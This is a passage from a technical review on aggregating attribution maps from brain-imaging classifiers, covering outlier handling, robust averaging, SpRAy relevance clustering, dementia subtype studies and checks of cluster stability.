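An outlying map may come from a faulty scan or faulty alignment. If the warp to the template fails, relevance from the hippocampus ends up in the tissue next to it. *Frequent Seizures Are Associated with a Network of Gray Matter Atrophy*, an epilepsy study that did not use attribution maps, handled such scans in a common way. The team checked image homogeneity and alignment, excluded the ten people flagged, three of them healthy controls, and repeated the preprocessing. Because such a check uses only the scans, people can't be excluded for having unexpected attribution maps.

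A map may be an outlier because the prediction was wrong. Munroe and colleagues describe three studies of maps from failed classifications. In one misclassified Alzheimer's case, the network relied on structures unrelated to the disease, such as the skull. In a study of Parkinson's disease, noise and unusually bright spots influenced the failed predictions. In the third study, a tumour classifier's maps highlighted the tumour when the prediction was right but showed no clear pattern when it was wrong. These maps may still be faithful to what the network used when it made the mistake.

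An outlying map may have a very large total. Under LRP's conservation rule, that total equals the network's output score. Suppose two patients have output scores of 3 and 12, which the network converts to probabilities of 95 percent and almost 100 percent. Both patients get the same diagnosis, but the second has four times as much weight in the average map.

Outlying maps can come from a failed training run. If a study pools maps from several networks and one network learned nothing, its maps can be outliers for every person in the study.

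Finally, an outlying map may show a rare but real pattern. In some people with Alzheimer's disease, the damage begins at the back of the brain instead of around the hippocampus. A network might correctly highlight the back of the brain for them, and their maps would be far from everyone else's.

| Cause | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed alignment or artefact | The scan and its alignment with the template | Repair the preprocessing or remove the person |
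| Wrong prediction | The prediction against the diagnosis | Keep the map, or show misclassified people separately |
| Very large total | The map's total against the others | Keep the map and scale it |
| Failed training run | Accuracy on validation data | Remove the whole run |
| Rare but real pattern | Whether the scan and prediction are sound, and whether others share the pattern | Keep the map and describe the pattern |

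Only a faulty scan or a failed run justifies removing a map. A map's distance from the others isn't enough to identify these cases, because a misaligned scan and an unusual form of the disease can produce maps that are equally far from the rest.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose nine maps score 1 at a voxel and a tenth scores 31. The mean is 4, although no map has a score near 4. The median is 1, and so is the 10 percent trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the scores and averages the rest.

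The mean moves so far because it minimises squared distances. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) notes that the mean has the smallest total squared L2 distance to the individual maps, while the feature-by-feature median has the smallest total L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences). In the example, the squared differences sum to 810 around the mean of 4 and 900 around the median of 1. The absolute differences sum to 54 around the mean and 30 around the median.

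An estimator's breakdown point is the share of maps that can be arbitrarily wrong before the result can be arbitrarily wrong too. It is 0 for the mean, 10 percent for the 10 percent trimmed mean and 50 percent for the median. If a second map in the example scores 31, the trimmed mean rises to 4.75. The median stays at 1 until five of the ten maps score 31, when it rises to 16.

This protection reduces precision when there are no outlying maps. For normally distributed scores, the median needs 57 percent more maps than the mean to be equally precise. Caraker and colleagues put the loss of efficiency at 0.8 percent for 5 percent trimming and 3.5 percent for 10 percent trimming. The standard large-sample formula gives higher values, 2.6 and 6 percent, but the loss from light trimming is still small. If all the maps come from one network, however, neither trimming nor the median reduces the error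 the maps share.

A more serious problem is that the median can remove real minority patterns as well as artefacts. If a region scores 10 in four of ten patients and 0 in the other six, its mean is 4 and its median is 0. If three patients each have a lesion in a different region, with maps (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is 0 in every region, even though the network found a lesion in every patient. Trimming is milder, but it may drop different people at each voxel, so the final map doesn't describe any particular group of people.

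Scaling every map to the same total solves a different problem. *Neuroanatomical and clinical factors predicting future cognitive impairment* divides each voxel's score by the sum of scores over the brain, so every person has the same total weight. How scaling affects the ten-map example depends on why the tenth map scores 31.

| Tenth map | Its total | The voxel's share of that total | Average share over ten maps |
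|---|---|---|---|
| 31 times stronger everywhere | 3,100 | 1% | 1% |
| Stronger at this voxel only | 130 | 24% | 3.3% |
| Same total, concentrated at this voxel | 100 | 31% | 4% |

Scaling corrects for a map that is too strong overall, but it does little about one with an unusual pattern. When a network finds almost no evidence in a scan, the map may be mostly noise, and scaling gives it as much weight as a clear map. In signed maps, the positive and negative scores can nearly cancel, so dividing by their sum can produce very large values. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores avoids this.

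### A detection procedure

In a study with one network and maps of 500 people, each with a million voxels, noise makes every map lie far from every other, so the researcher first reduces each map to a few numbers. These can be the scores of atlas regions or of principal components, which are the directions along which the maps vary most. A distance that accounts for correlations requires estimating every variance and covariance, which means 5,050 values for 100 regions but only 55 for ten components. However, a map with relevance in an odd place may look ordinary on all ten components, so it helps to record how much of each map the components fail to reproduce.

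The next step is to measure how unusual each map is. If z is a map's list of component scores, m is the centre of all the maps and C is their covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. The robust version estimates m and C from a tightly packed majority of the maps, because outlying maps can otherwise distort both estimates enough to go undetected. In the ten-map example, the score of 31 raises the standard deviation to 9.5, so the score lies only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. A cut-off of three standard deviations would miss it however large it was, because no value in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

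Measuring from the median solves this. Suppose the nine ordinary scores run from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is then 0.25. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 0.37. The score of 31 is 81 times this value away from the median.

A single centre is a poor reference point if the maps form several groups. A local density score instead compares a map's distances to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own. If ten patients share a rare pattern, a score based on five neighbours will not flag them, while one based on 20 may flag all ten. Clustering the maps is an alternative to removing any, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses it to find atypical patterns.

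The researcher should set the threshold before seeing how it changes the population map. If the ten component scores are normally distributed, D² exceeds 20.5 in 2.5 percent of people and 29.6 in 0.1 percent. In a sample of 500 with no faulty maps, the lower threshold would flag 12 or 13 people, and the higher one would usually flag nobody or one person. Real attribution scores often have heavier tails, so both thresholds would flag more people. A rule that removes the most distant 5 percent is worse, because it removes 25 people whether or not anything is wrong with their maps.

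Researchers should inspect a flagged map before deciding whether to remove it. They check the scan, its alignment and the prediction, ideally without knowing how removal would change the result, and record a reason for each decision. They then report the population map with and without the removed people, how closely the two versions agree, and how many people were removed from each group. The group counts matter because patients may move more in the scanner than healthy people do, so a rule about image quality can remove the most severely ill.

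*Detection of Multiple Influential Observations on Model Selection* (2024) identifies the observations that most affect a model predicting pain from brain activity, then compares the brain regions the model selects with and without them. The data come from 33 people who received heat on the forearm at six temperatures, giving 198 pain scores, each with the activity of 489 brain regions. The study treats the 198 observations as separate, although each person supplied six. For a population map, removing all of a person's observations is usually better than removing single ones, because that person's anatomy and alignment error may affect all six.

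### Leave-one-out influence

An outlying map need not matter for the result. Its influence is the change in the population map when the researcher leaves it out. For a mean M over n people, the influence of person i is

M − M without i = (Rᵢ − M) / (n − 1)

where Rᵢ is that person's map. In the ten-map example, the outlying map has an influence of (31 − 4)/9 = 3, so leaving it out lowers the mean from 4 to 1. If 399 people scored 1 and one scored 31, the mean would be 1.075 and the influence only 0.075. The map is just as unusual as before, but the researcher can safely keep it. The same calculation can be done for the conclusion itself, by counting how many of the top ten regions change when each person is left out.

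Leaving out one person at a time can miss outlying maps that resemble each other. If eight maps score 1 and two score 31, the mean is 7. Removing one of the high-scoring maps lowers the mean only to 4.3, and removing both lowers it to 1. The pain study therefore looks for several influential observations together.

The formula also holds only if the network stays the same. If the person was in the training data, leaving her out completely means retraining, and the new map will differ partly because training runs vary. To separate her influence from this noise, researchers have to train several networks with her data and several without. Doing this for everyone in a large study usually takes too much computation.

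### Outlying models

The same procedure works for whole networks, with one population map per network and the same people in each. Ten networks are too few to estimate a covariance matrix, but the researcher can calculate each map's median correlation with the other nine. Suppose nine of the maps correlate at about 0.7 with each other, and the tenth correlates at about 0.1 with all of them. If the tenth network predicts no better than chance on validation data, the run failed and the researcher can exclude its map. A minimum accuracy, like the one DASH uses, would have detected the failure without anyone looking at the map.

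Suppose nine of ten retrained networks score a region 5 and the tenth scores it 15. If the tenth is as accurate as the others, its map is evidence of how much retraining changes the result (unless its signs are merely inverted, which is a separate problem). Removing it would lower the estimated model variance from 10 to 0. But if one run in ten produces such a network, another team that trains ten networks has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one, so the map would look far more stable than it is.

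The median and the trimmed mean also apply here. With 25 networks, 5 percent trimming drops the highest and the lowest score for each feature. A median over 40 networks is about as precise as a mean over 25 and can tolerate up to 19 failed networks. However, training 15 more networks is a lot of extra work when checking accuracy would usually find the failed ones.

### Evidence from related problems

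There is little evidence that removing outlying maps improves a population map, and most of it comes from other kinds of data. The closest work on detection, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024), looks for unusual predictions by image classifiers. It calculates the relevance of each neuron in an inner layer, treating each neuron as a detector of one concept, such as feathers or water. For each class, it fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these relevance scores. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, a typical way the classifier recognises that class. A prediction with a low likelihood under the whole mixture is an outlier.

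In one test, Dreyer and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into families, such as eight kinds of cat, and measured how well the likelihood for one class separated that class's images from those of the other classes in its family. With LRP, a random outlier scored as more unusual than a random ordinary image 71 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using the neurons' activations instead of their relevance gave 54 to 61 percent. Relevance therefore helps identify unusual predictions, but a threshold would miss many of them or flag many ordinary images. They also warn that their covariance estimates become unstable with few data points, and many brain-imaging studies have far fewer people than ImageNet has images.

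Their results also show why an outlying map may be worth keeping. In the carton class, they found a cluster of outliers that were images of cats sitting in cartons, and the network was using the cats as evidence for a carton. When the team allowed more prototypes, the cats got their own, so whether they counted as outliers depended on the number of prototypes. For the ordinary carton prototype, the network relied mainly on a Chinese watermark printed across the images. Removing the outliers would have hidden the network's reliance on cats and left its more common flaw, the reliance on the watermark, in the average.

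The best evidence that removing outliers can help comes from brain morphometry, which compares the amount of tissue in a patient's brain with that in a reference group of healthy people. In *Removing outliers from the normative database improves regional atrophy detection* (2024), Schultz, Hedderich and colleagues compared each reference scan with the others on three quality measures and removed any scan that was an outlier on at least one. Readers then looked for signs of dementia in 81 patients and 37 healthy people. With a reference group of 164 people from 164 scanners, removing outliers raised the share of patients they detected from 47 to 61 percent, or about 11 more patients. With a second reference group from a single scanner, the improvement was not statistically significant. Readers raised no false alarms with either reference group, though with 37 healthy people the true rate could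 still be several percent.

Schultz and colleagues judged the cleaning by whether it helped detect a disease confirmed by biomarkers, a test it could have failed. But their study used no neural network or attribution maps. Outliers in a reference group widen the range that counts as normal and make real shrinkage harder to see, whereas outliers in a population map shift the average. The gain in detection therefore doesn't show how much cleaning would improve a population map.

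*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) examines explanations that consist of the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. In a classifier of dogs and fish, the same few ambiguous images explained many different predictions. These images were class outliers, meaning training examples that the model fits badly. Standard influence functions, which approximate the effect of leaving out a training example, chose examples with an average similarity of about 0.5 to the image being explained. A method that suppresses class outliers raised this to about 0.7.

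Nematov and colleagues tested correctness by planting rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling all French messages as spam, and checking whether the explanations contained messages the rule applied to. The rule applied to 76 to 82 percent of the examples chosen by influence functions, compared with 20 to 30 percent for the method that suppresses outliers. Many messages that followed or broke the rule were hard to fit, so the method had discarded the examples that revealed the rule. They conclude that removing outliers outright may not always be advisable. A rare form of a disease could disappear from a population map in the same way, although the study didn't test attribution maps.

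There are few direct tests on attribution scores. In the closest experiment, Caraker and colleagues replaced some of 25 models with deliberately corrupted ones and measured how often pairs of features swapped ranks.

| Corrupted models | Swap rate, mean | Swap rate, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 of 25 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 12 of 25 | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| 20 of 25 | 4.7% | 4.4% |

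The ranking became more stable as the ensemble got worse. Caraker and colleagues explain that the corrupted models break the symmetry between interchangeable features, so the same feature ranks higher more often. The experiment can't confirm, as they claim it does, that the mean is the best choice for ordinary ensembles, because a measure that improves when 20 of 25 models are corrupted can't be used to judge which average is closer to the truth.

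### The circularity objection

Discarding maps that disagree with the rest will raise the measured agreement even if the maps are pure noise. Suppose a voxel's scores in 100 people are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Discarding the ten highest and ten lowest leaves 80 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.66. The usual formula then gives the average a standard error of 0.074, down from 0.1, which overstates its precision. Over many repeats of the study, the trimmed average would have a standard deviation of 0.103, slightly more than the 0.1 of the untrimmed average.

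Researchers can fix the rule for removing outlying maps in advance and measure robustness on people and training runs not used to set it. They develop the rule on a pilot group, apply it to the main sample, and compare the result with a population map of new people under newly trained networks. The cleaned map should agree with the new map better than the uncleaned map does if the rule removed mostly errors, but not if it removed only inconvenient noise.

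This works only if no new maps are dropped, or if the rule for dropping them doesn't refer to the expected pattern. Suppose the rule, fixed in advance, drops every map that correlates negatively with the pilot map. If all the maps are random scores over 100 regions, about half will survive, and the survivors will have an average correlation of 0.08 with the pilot map. Averaging 200 survivors cancels most of their noise but keeps this slight resemblance. Two such averages from separate groups of people then have an expected correlation of about 0.56, even though the original maps share no pattern. If the second average includes everyone in its group, the expected correlation is zero.

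Rules based on alignment quality or a network's accuracy avoid most of this problem because they don't use the attribution maps. When a rule does use the maps and the researcher wants to clean both samples, the researcher needs to clean the baseline maps the same way. This can be done by training networks on shuffled labels, applying the same rule to their maps, and reporting how well the resulting population maps agree. If their correlation is 0.56, a correlation of 0.6 between the real population maps is barely above the baseline.

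## Grouping people by their relevance patterns

Suppose a model relies only on region A in 60 percent of patients and only on region B in the other 40 percent. The individual maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.6, 0.4), which matches no patient's map. The ranking of the regions is also unreliable in small samples. In a random sample of 20, B patients outnumber A patients 13 percent of the time and equal them in number another 12 percent. The median map would usually be (1, 0), which omits the B pattern. Averaging each group separately gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in every sample that contains both groups.

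Real maps also vary within groups, so splitting people up has a cost. Take a group that makes up a share q of the population. Let w be the standard deviation of a feature's scores within each group, and d the difference between the two groups' averages. With n people in total, the overall average has a variance of [w² + q(1 − q)d²]/n, and the group's average has a variance of w²/(qn). The group's average is more stable than the overall one only if

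w < q · d

In the example, d is 1, so the map for the B patients is more stable than the overall map only if w is below 0.4. For a pattern that occurs in 5 percent of patients, the limit is 0.05. At features where the groups don't differ, splitting always makes the map less stable, because each average covers fewer patients. The formula assumes that the researcher knows which group each patient belongs to.

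Average attribution maps can hide groups in photographs too. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average map for ships is strongest at the centre of the image. The paper proposes Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find such groups in large datasets. SpRAy sorts attribution maps into relevance clusters, which are groups of maps that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

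### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The researcher first computes an LRP map for every image of one class, then shrinks all the maps to the same small size. Many researchers also normalise them. In a comparison with SpRAy, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) added up the relevance in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, set negative values to zero and divided each map by its length. Summing over blocks speeds up the computation and reduces the effect of small shifts in position.

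The next step turns the maps into a graph. Each map is a point, and lines connect it to the k maps most similar to it, for example by L2 distance. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, give the formulas. A is a table with a 1 for every connected pair and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists each point's number of connections on its diagonal. The graph's Laplacian is

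L = D − A

The eigenvalues of L show how close the graph is to splitting into separate parts. If we assign a number xᵢ to each person, then xᵀLx is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all connected pairs. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, assigning 1 to everyone in one part and 0 to everyone in the other makes this sum zero, because no connected pair differs. L therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate part. Adding a few connections between the parts raises one of those zeros slightly.

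For example, suppose six people form two groups of three, with everyone connected within each group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one connection between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap, suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.44 is about (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so its signs separate the groups.

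With more people, the researcher uses the first few eigenvectors as coordinates for each person and groups the people with a standard method such as k-means, which assigns everyone to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Finally, the researcher averages the maps in each cluster and looks at them alongside the original images. Many studies also include a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which places similar maps close together. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't count the plot as part of the analysis, which is sensible because t-SNE can make pure noise look clustered.

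In real data the eigengap is often less clear than in the example. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy, calls choosing the number of clusters a critical decision. The number of neighbours, k, also affects the clusters. If k is 10, a group of five people can't form a separate part of the graph, because each of them must connect to at least six people outside the group.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues give no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering, and suggests that it may suit clusters with irregular shapes. *Disentangled Explanations* replaced it with k-means, using four clusters, partly because k-means is more robust.

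### What SpRAy found

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. For horses, they found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text that appears in about a fifth of the horse images. Removing the tag from a horse image weakened the prediction considerably, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

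Images with the tag form two clusters, one of upright images and one of wide ones, probably because giving all the maps the same shape puts the text in a different place in each group. SpRAy split one strategy into two clusters, so the number of clusters isn't the number of strategies.

SpRAy's aeroplane result is more convincing evidence for the method than the horse example, because the team had already found the horse tag by inspecting individual maps. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which usually continued the plain blue of the sky. The team had missed this when it inspected maps from all 20 categories by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

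In both cases, the researchers used the clusters only to find something worth testing, and then confirmed it with an experiment on the images, so it didn't matter whether the same clusters would appear in another sample. Reproducibility does matter when a study presents the average map of each cluster as a finding about a subgroup of patients.

Anders and colleagues have published free software for the whole procedure. Zennit computes the attribution maps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the clusters next to the images. When they repeated the horse analysis, they found several small clusters separate from the main one, each with a slightly different copyright notice.

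They also tested SpRAy on an artefact they had planted. For each of ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained one network on clean images and another after adding a grey square of 2 × 2 pixels to half of the images in one class. They repeated this five times per pair. When the square appeared on the wrong class in the test images, the networks trained with it were consistently less accurate than the clean ones, so they had learned to rely on it. The team then measured how well straight boundaries separated the clusters in the affected class. The separation improved considerably for some pairs of classes, but not consistently, even though a square that was always in the same corner and in half of the class's images should have been easy to detect. Poorly separated clusters are therefore weak evidence that a model uses only one strategy.

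### What counts as similar

Clustering requires a measure of distance between maps, and different measures can group the same people differently. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) compare how maps rank the features. They take the absolute values in each map, divide them by their total, and calculate a weighted version of Kendall's tau. Each pair of features i and j that two maps rank in opposite orders adds wᵢ · wⱼ to the distance, where wᵢ is feature i's share of one map multiplied by its share of the other. They then group the maps with k-medoids, which works like k-means but uses an actual person's map, the medoid, as the centre of each group.

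For the maps P = (0.9, 0.1), Q = (0.55, 0.45) and R = (0.45, 0.55), L2 distance groups Q with R because their scores are close, while the rank distance groups Q with P because the first region scores highest in both. The rank distance suits a researcher who wants to know which region scores highest in each person, but with this distance a little noise can move someone with a map like Q into the other group.

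The weights also have a serious flaw, because they can make opposite maps appear identical. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the beginning of this section have a rank distance of zero because every weight is zero. The distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which rely mostly on opposite regions, is 0.008. This is smaller than the distance of 0.061 between Q and R, which each rely on both regions almost equally. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a weighted version of Spearman's measure as a faster alternative, but it multiplies the shares in the same way, so it also gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a distance of zero.

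Their method nevertheless worked on simulated data much like the two-group example. In one group only feature A was informative, and in the other only feature B. The method worked because maps from the same group ranked the features in the same order, which made the distance between them zero. With equal groups, it divided 2,000 test cases into 953 and 1,047. When A was informative in 75 percent of cases, it put 72 percent in the A group. However, both features ranged from 0 to 2 in the first group and from 3 to 5 in the second, so clustering the raw data would have found the groups just as easily.

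On a mushroom dataset, the method found three groups, but on average all three shared eight of their ten leading features, so they look more like variations on one pattern than separate strategies. Using a medoid, the map of the group's most central person, also makes a group's map less stable than an average would, because when there are many features, even that map contains a lot of the person's own noise.

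*SUBPLEX*, developed by Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), keeps the sizes of the scores but uses principal components to reduce the number of features before running k-means. They tested this on 10,000 simulated cases in two equal groups, with two informative features and between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of noise. K-means alone became much less accurate as they added noise, but it remained accurate and ran much faster when they used principal components first.

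Each noise column held random values between 0 and 0.5, which add about 0.04 to the squared distance between any two maps. A thousand columns add about 42, give or take 1.6. The difference between the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) adds only 2, so it is hard to detect. Principal components can recover it because the two informative features vary together across people, while the noise columns vary independently.

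Noise in brain maps is rarely independent, so the leading components may describe head size or the network's confidence rather than groups of people. Small groups may also be missing from the components that the researcher keeps. A group that makes up a share q of the sample adds variance in proportion to q(1 − q), so a pattern found in 2 percent of people contributes about a thirteenth as much as one found in half of them.

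### Two studies of dementia

Medical researchers hope that relevance clusters will correspond to subtypes of a disease. *Clusters in Explanation Space* (2019) used them to look for subtypes of cancer, and two studies from 2025 applied the idea to dementia.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, used SpRAy on maps of R2*, an MRI measurement that increases with the amount of iron in grey matter. Their networks classified 226 scans of Alzheimer's patients and 226 scans of healthy people. Average accuracy was 64 percent with training on full images, 77 percent on images without the skull, and 76 percent on full images with a training procedure that encouraged relevance inside the brain.

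The attribution maps were clustered twice, once in each person's own space and once after warping them to the MNI152 template. For the network trained without the skull, the clusters in the original space partly reflected the shape and size of the brain, and they merged after warping. Only the network with guided training produced clusters that matched the diagnosis, and only after warping. One of its clusters contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Another contained mostly healthy people and had equal relevance on both sides. A third contained both patients and healthy people and had more relevance on the left.

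The study shows that alignment can change the clusters, but it doesn't establish that the clusters are subtypes. The 226 patient scans came from only 117 patients, while the 226 healthy scans came from 219 people. Repeated scans of one person probably produce similar maps, which become neighbours in the graph, so a cluster of patients may partly consist of repeated scans of a few people. The team kept each person's scans together when dividing the data for training and testing, but this doesn't stop repeated scans from affecting the clusters. The difference between left and right may also be a split between similar structures that changes when the network is retrained. Tinauer and colleagues report no test of whether the clusters recur.

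Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, used data from 3,253 people in six cohorts. They trained a network to distinguish healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease (including early memory impairment) and those with frontotemporal dementia. They then calculated each region's LRP relevance per unit of volume and adjusted it for age, sex, brain size and scanner strength. They added two measures of brain shape, regional volume and cortical thickness, and sorted the people into two clusters.

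They compared the clusters with the diagnoses using several measures, including the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs of people that two groupings treat alike, either putting both people together or keeping them apart. The adjusted version corrects for chance:

ARI = (Rand index − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Suppose one grouping divides 20 people into groups of 12 and 8, and another moves two people from the larger group to the smaller one. Of the 190 pairs of people, 154 are either together in both groupings or apart in both, so the Rand index is 0.81. Random groupings with these group sizes would average 0.50. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) rescales the Rand index so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here it is (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62.

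The next table also shows the silhouette score, which compares each person's distance to their own cluster with their distance to the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation.

| Features used for clustering | ARI with diagnosis | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Volume and thickness | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, volume and thickness | 0.57 | 0.35 |

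The combined features produced clusters that agreed best with the diagnosis but were less distinct than those from relevance alone. Clear separation therefore does not guarantee that clusters match anything medically important.

The clusters agree with the diagnoses partly because the method used the diagnoses. The network was trained on them, so its relevance scores contain information about them. The team also clustered only the 81 features with the strongest statistical link to the diagnoses. The framework is therefore less "unsupervised" than its title suggests, and an ARI of 0.57 doesn't show that the clusters would have emerged without the labels.

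The later course of the disease is better evidence, because the team didn't use it to form the clusters. In one cluster, scores on a 30-point memory and thinking test fell by 0.54 points per year, compared with 0.02 in the other. About 10 percent of the first cluster moved to a more severe stage each year, compared with 3.3 percent of the second. But the first cluster also had more people with already advanced disease, which probably explains part of the difference.

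Singh and colleagues tested stability with a four-fold check. The assignments to the two clusters had a kappa of 0.77, excellent on the scale that Nogueira and colleagues adopt. The check varied only the people used for clustering, so it doesn't show whether a retrained network would produce the same groups. The team chose two clusters by hand after also looking at three and four. With three, a fairly uniform cluster of people with frontotemporal dementia appeared, but the team judged that it added little to the explanations.

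### Clusters where there are no groups

K-means divides any data into the number of clusters requested. Suppose relevance in the hippocampus follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. K-means with two clusters splits people at about 5, into groups that average about 4.2 and 5.8. A paper could describe these as patients with low and high reliance on the hippocampus, although most people lie near the middle and no gap separates the groups.

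These groups would also pass a test of stability. If two teams each split a separate sample of 400 people, their splits would assign about 96 percent of new people to the same group, an ARI of about 0.86. Stable groups can be a useful summary, but their stability isn't evidence of distinct subtypes.

Choosing the number of clusters by the silhouette score doesn't solve this, because the score needs at least two clusters. A researcher who starts with the silhouette, as Ibrahim and colleagues advise, can never conclude that there is only one group. The eigengap can at least indicate a single group, when the largest gap falls after the first eigenvalue.

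A better check is to simulate relevance maps from a single cluster with the same averages and correlations as the real maps, then run the complete procedure on them, including the choice of the number of clusters, and repeat this many times. If the real data have a silhouette score of 0.48 and the simulated data usually reach 0.45, the evidence for separate groups is weak. Shuffling the labels before training tests a different possibility, that the clusters have nothing to do with the disease. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which clusters models instead of people, found an average of two clusters even with shuffled labels.

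Differences in scale can also create clusters. The maps (3, 1) and (12, 4) have the same pattern, but their L2 distance is 9.5, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) are only 2.8 apart. Without scaling, k-means would probably group people by how confident the network was. Poor alignment can also separate people with the same pattern, according to the position or shape of their brains. Clustering the scans too helps to detect this. If the scans and the attribution maps produce nearly the same groups, anatomy may explain the clusters better than the network's strategy does. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* clusters both, but without first warping the maps to a common template.

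### Whether the groups recur

In a basic resampling check, the researcher draws two random subsets of, say, 80 percent of the people, clusters each subset separately, and calculates the ARI for the people in both. The researcher repeats this perhaps 100 times and reports the average and the spread. Each repeat should include every step that uses the data, such as choosing the features, components and number of clusters. Fixing these in advance on the full sample would make the groups look more stable than they are.

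This check leaves the network unchanged. To test the effect of retraining, the researcher trains two networks, clusters the same people's maps under each, and again calculates the ARI, which could be much lower than before. If regions A and B carry nearly the same information, one network may use A in 60 percent of patients and the other in 35 percent, so many patients would change groups even though their brains had not changed.

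*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) combines the results of many refits into one grouping. It fits a simple local model to each of 157 cars to explain predictions of their fuel economy, then repeats the fits after small random changes to the outcome data. A method called evidence accumulation counts how often each pair of cars falls in the same cluster. If two cars are together in 90 of 100 refits, their similarity is 0.9, and a final clustering uses these similarities. The study found three groups. The number of cylinders was informative among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement among the most efficient. If networks were retrained on the same patients, these counts would also show which patients have no settled group, such as a patient who is with one group in half of the runs and with another in the rest.

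*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) clustered the SHAP values from three kinds of classifier, using simulated data with known subgroups. All three appeared to find the same groups. Two clusters received similar predictions for different reasons, a difference that averaging would have hidden. However, the study compared the clusters by appearance, and it examined the neural network in detail because its clusters were the cleanest. Groups in real patients are likely to be less distinct than those built into a simulation.

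The ARI compares who is in each cluster, so it requires the same people in both runs. If the people differ, the researcher has to compare the clusters' maps instead. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may correspond to cluster 2 in the next. The usual solution is to correlate every map from one run with every map from the other and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. If the runs have different numbers of clusters, some will be left unmatched, and researchers should report how often this happens.

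Correlations between group maps can be high even if the groups don't match, because all the maps share the overall pattern. Suppose that pattern has a variance of 4 across features, and each group's deviation from it has a variance of 1. Two group maps with unrelated deviations still have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting each run's overall map first removes most of this shared part. Choosing the best pairing also raises agreement by chance, so the baseline from simulated people has to include the matching step.

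### Are group maps more robust than the overall map?

No study seems to have measured whether the maps of relevance clusters are more robust than the overall map of the same people. The studies of clusters covered here mostly measure separation, agreement with known labels or the stability of membership. Three studies in the review by Munroe and colleagues trained the same type of network on different sources of data, and all three concluded that their population maps were stable across datasets. An overall map can therefore reproduce reasonably well without grouping, at least by the measures those studies used.

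The formula at the start of this section shows when group maps should do better, but only for groups known in advance. In practice, errors in assigning people to groups add variation. If a new sample moves the boundary between two clusters, both average maps change, even if every individual map stays the same.

Directly comparing the stability of overall maps and cluster maps would require two separate samples of people, with several networks trained on each. The researcher would make an overall map and a set of cluster maps for each sample, match the clusters across samples, and use the same measure of agreement for both kinds of map. Cluster maps average fewer people, so the comparison should also include maps of random groups of the same sizes. If the cluster maps agree better than the random-group maps but worse than the overall maps, the clusters contain a reproducible difference between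 people, though the study needs more people to map it reliably.

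## Whether the average matches any of the models behind it

An average can be very stable and still match none of the models behind it, as in the earlier example of networks split between the hippocampus and the ventricles. Readers usually assume that a population map describes a model with the reported accuracy, so researchers should check whether any model with that accuracy matches the map.

### Models that predict equally well

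Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call a set of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. In symbols,

R(ε) = all models f in the class F with loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε

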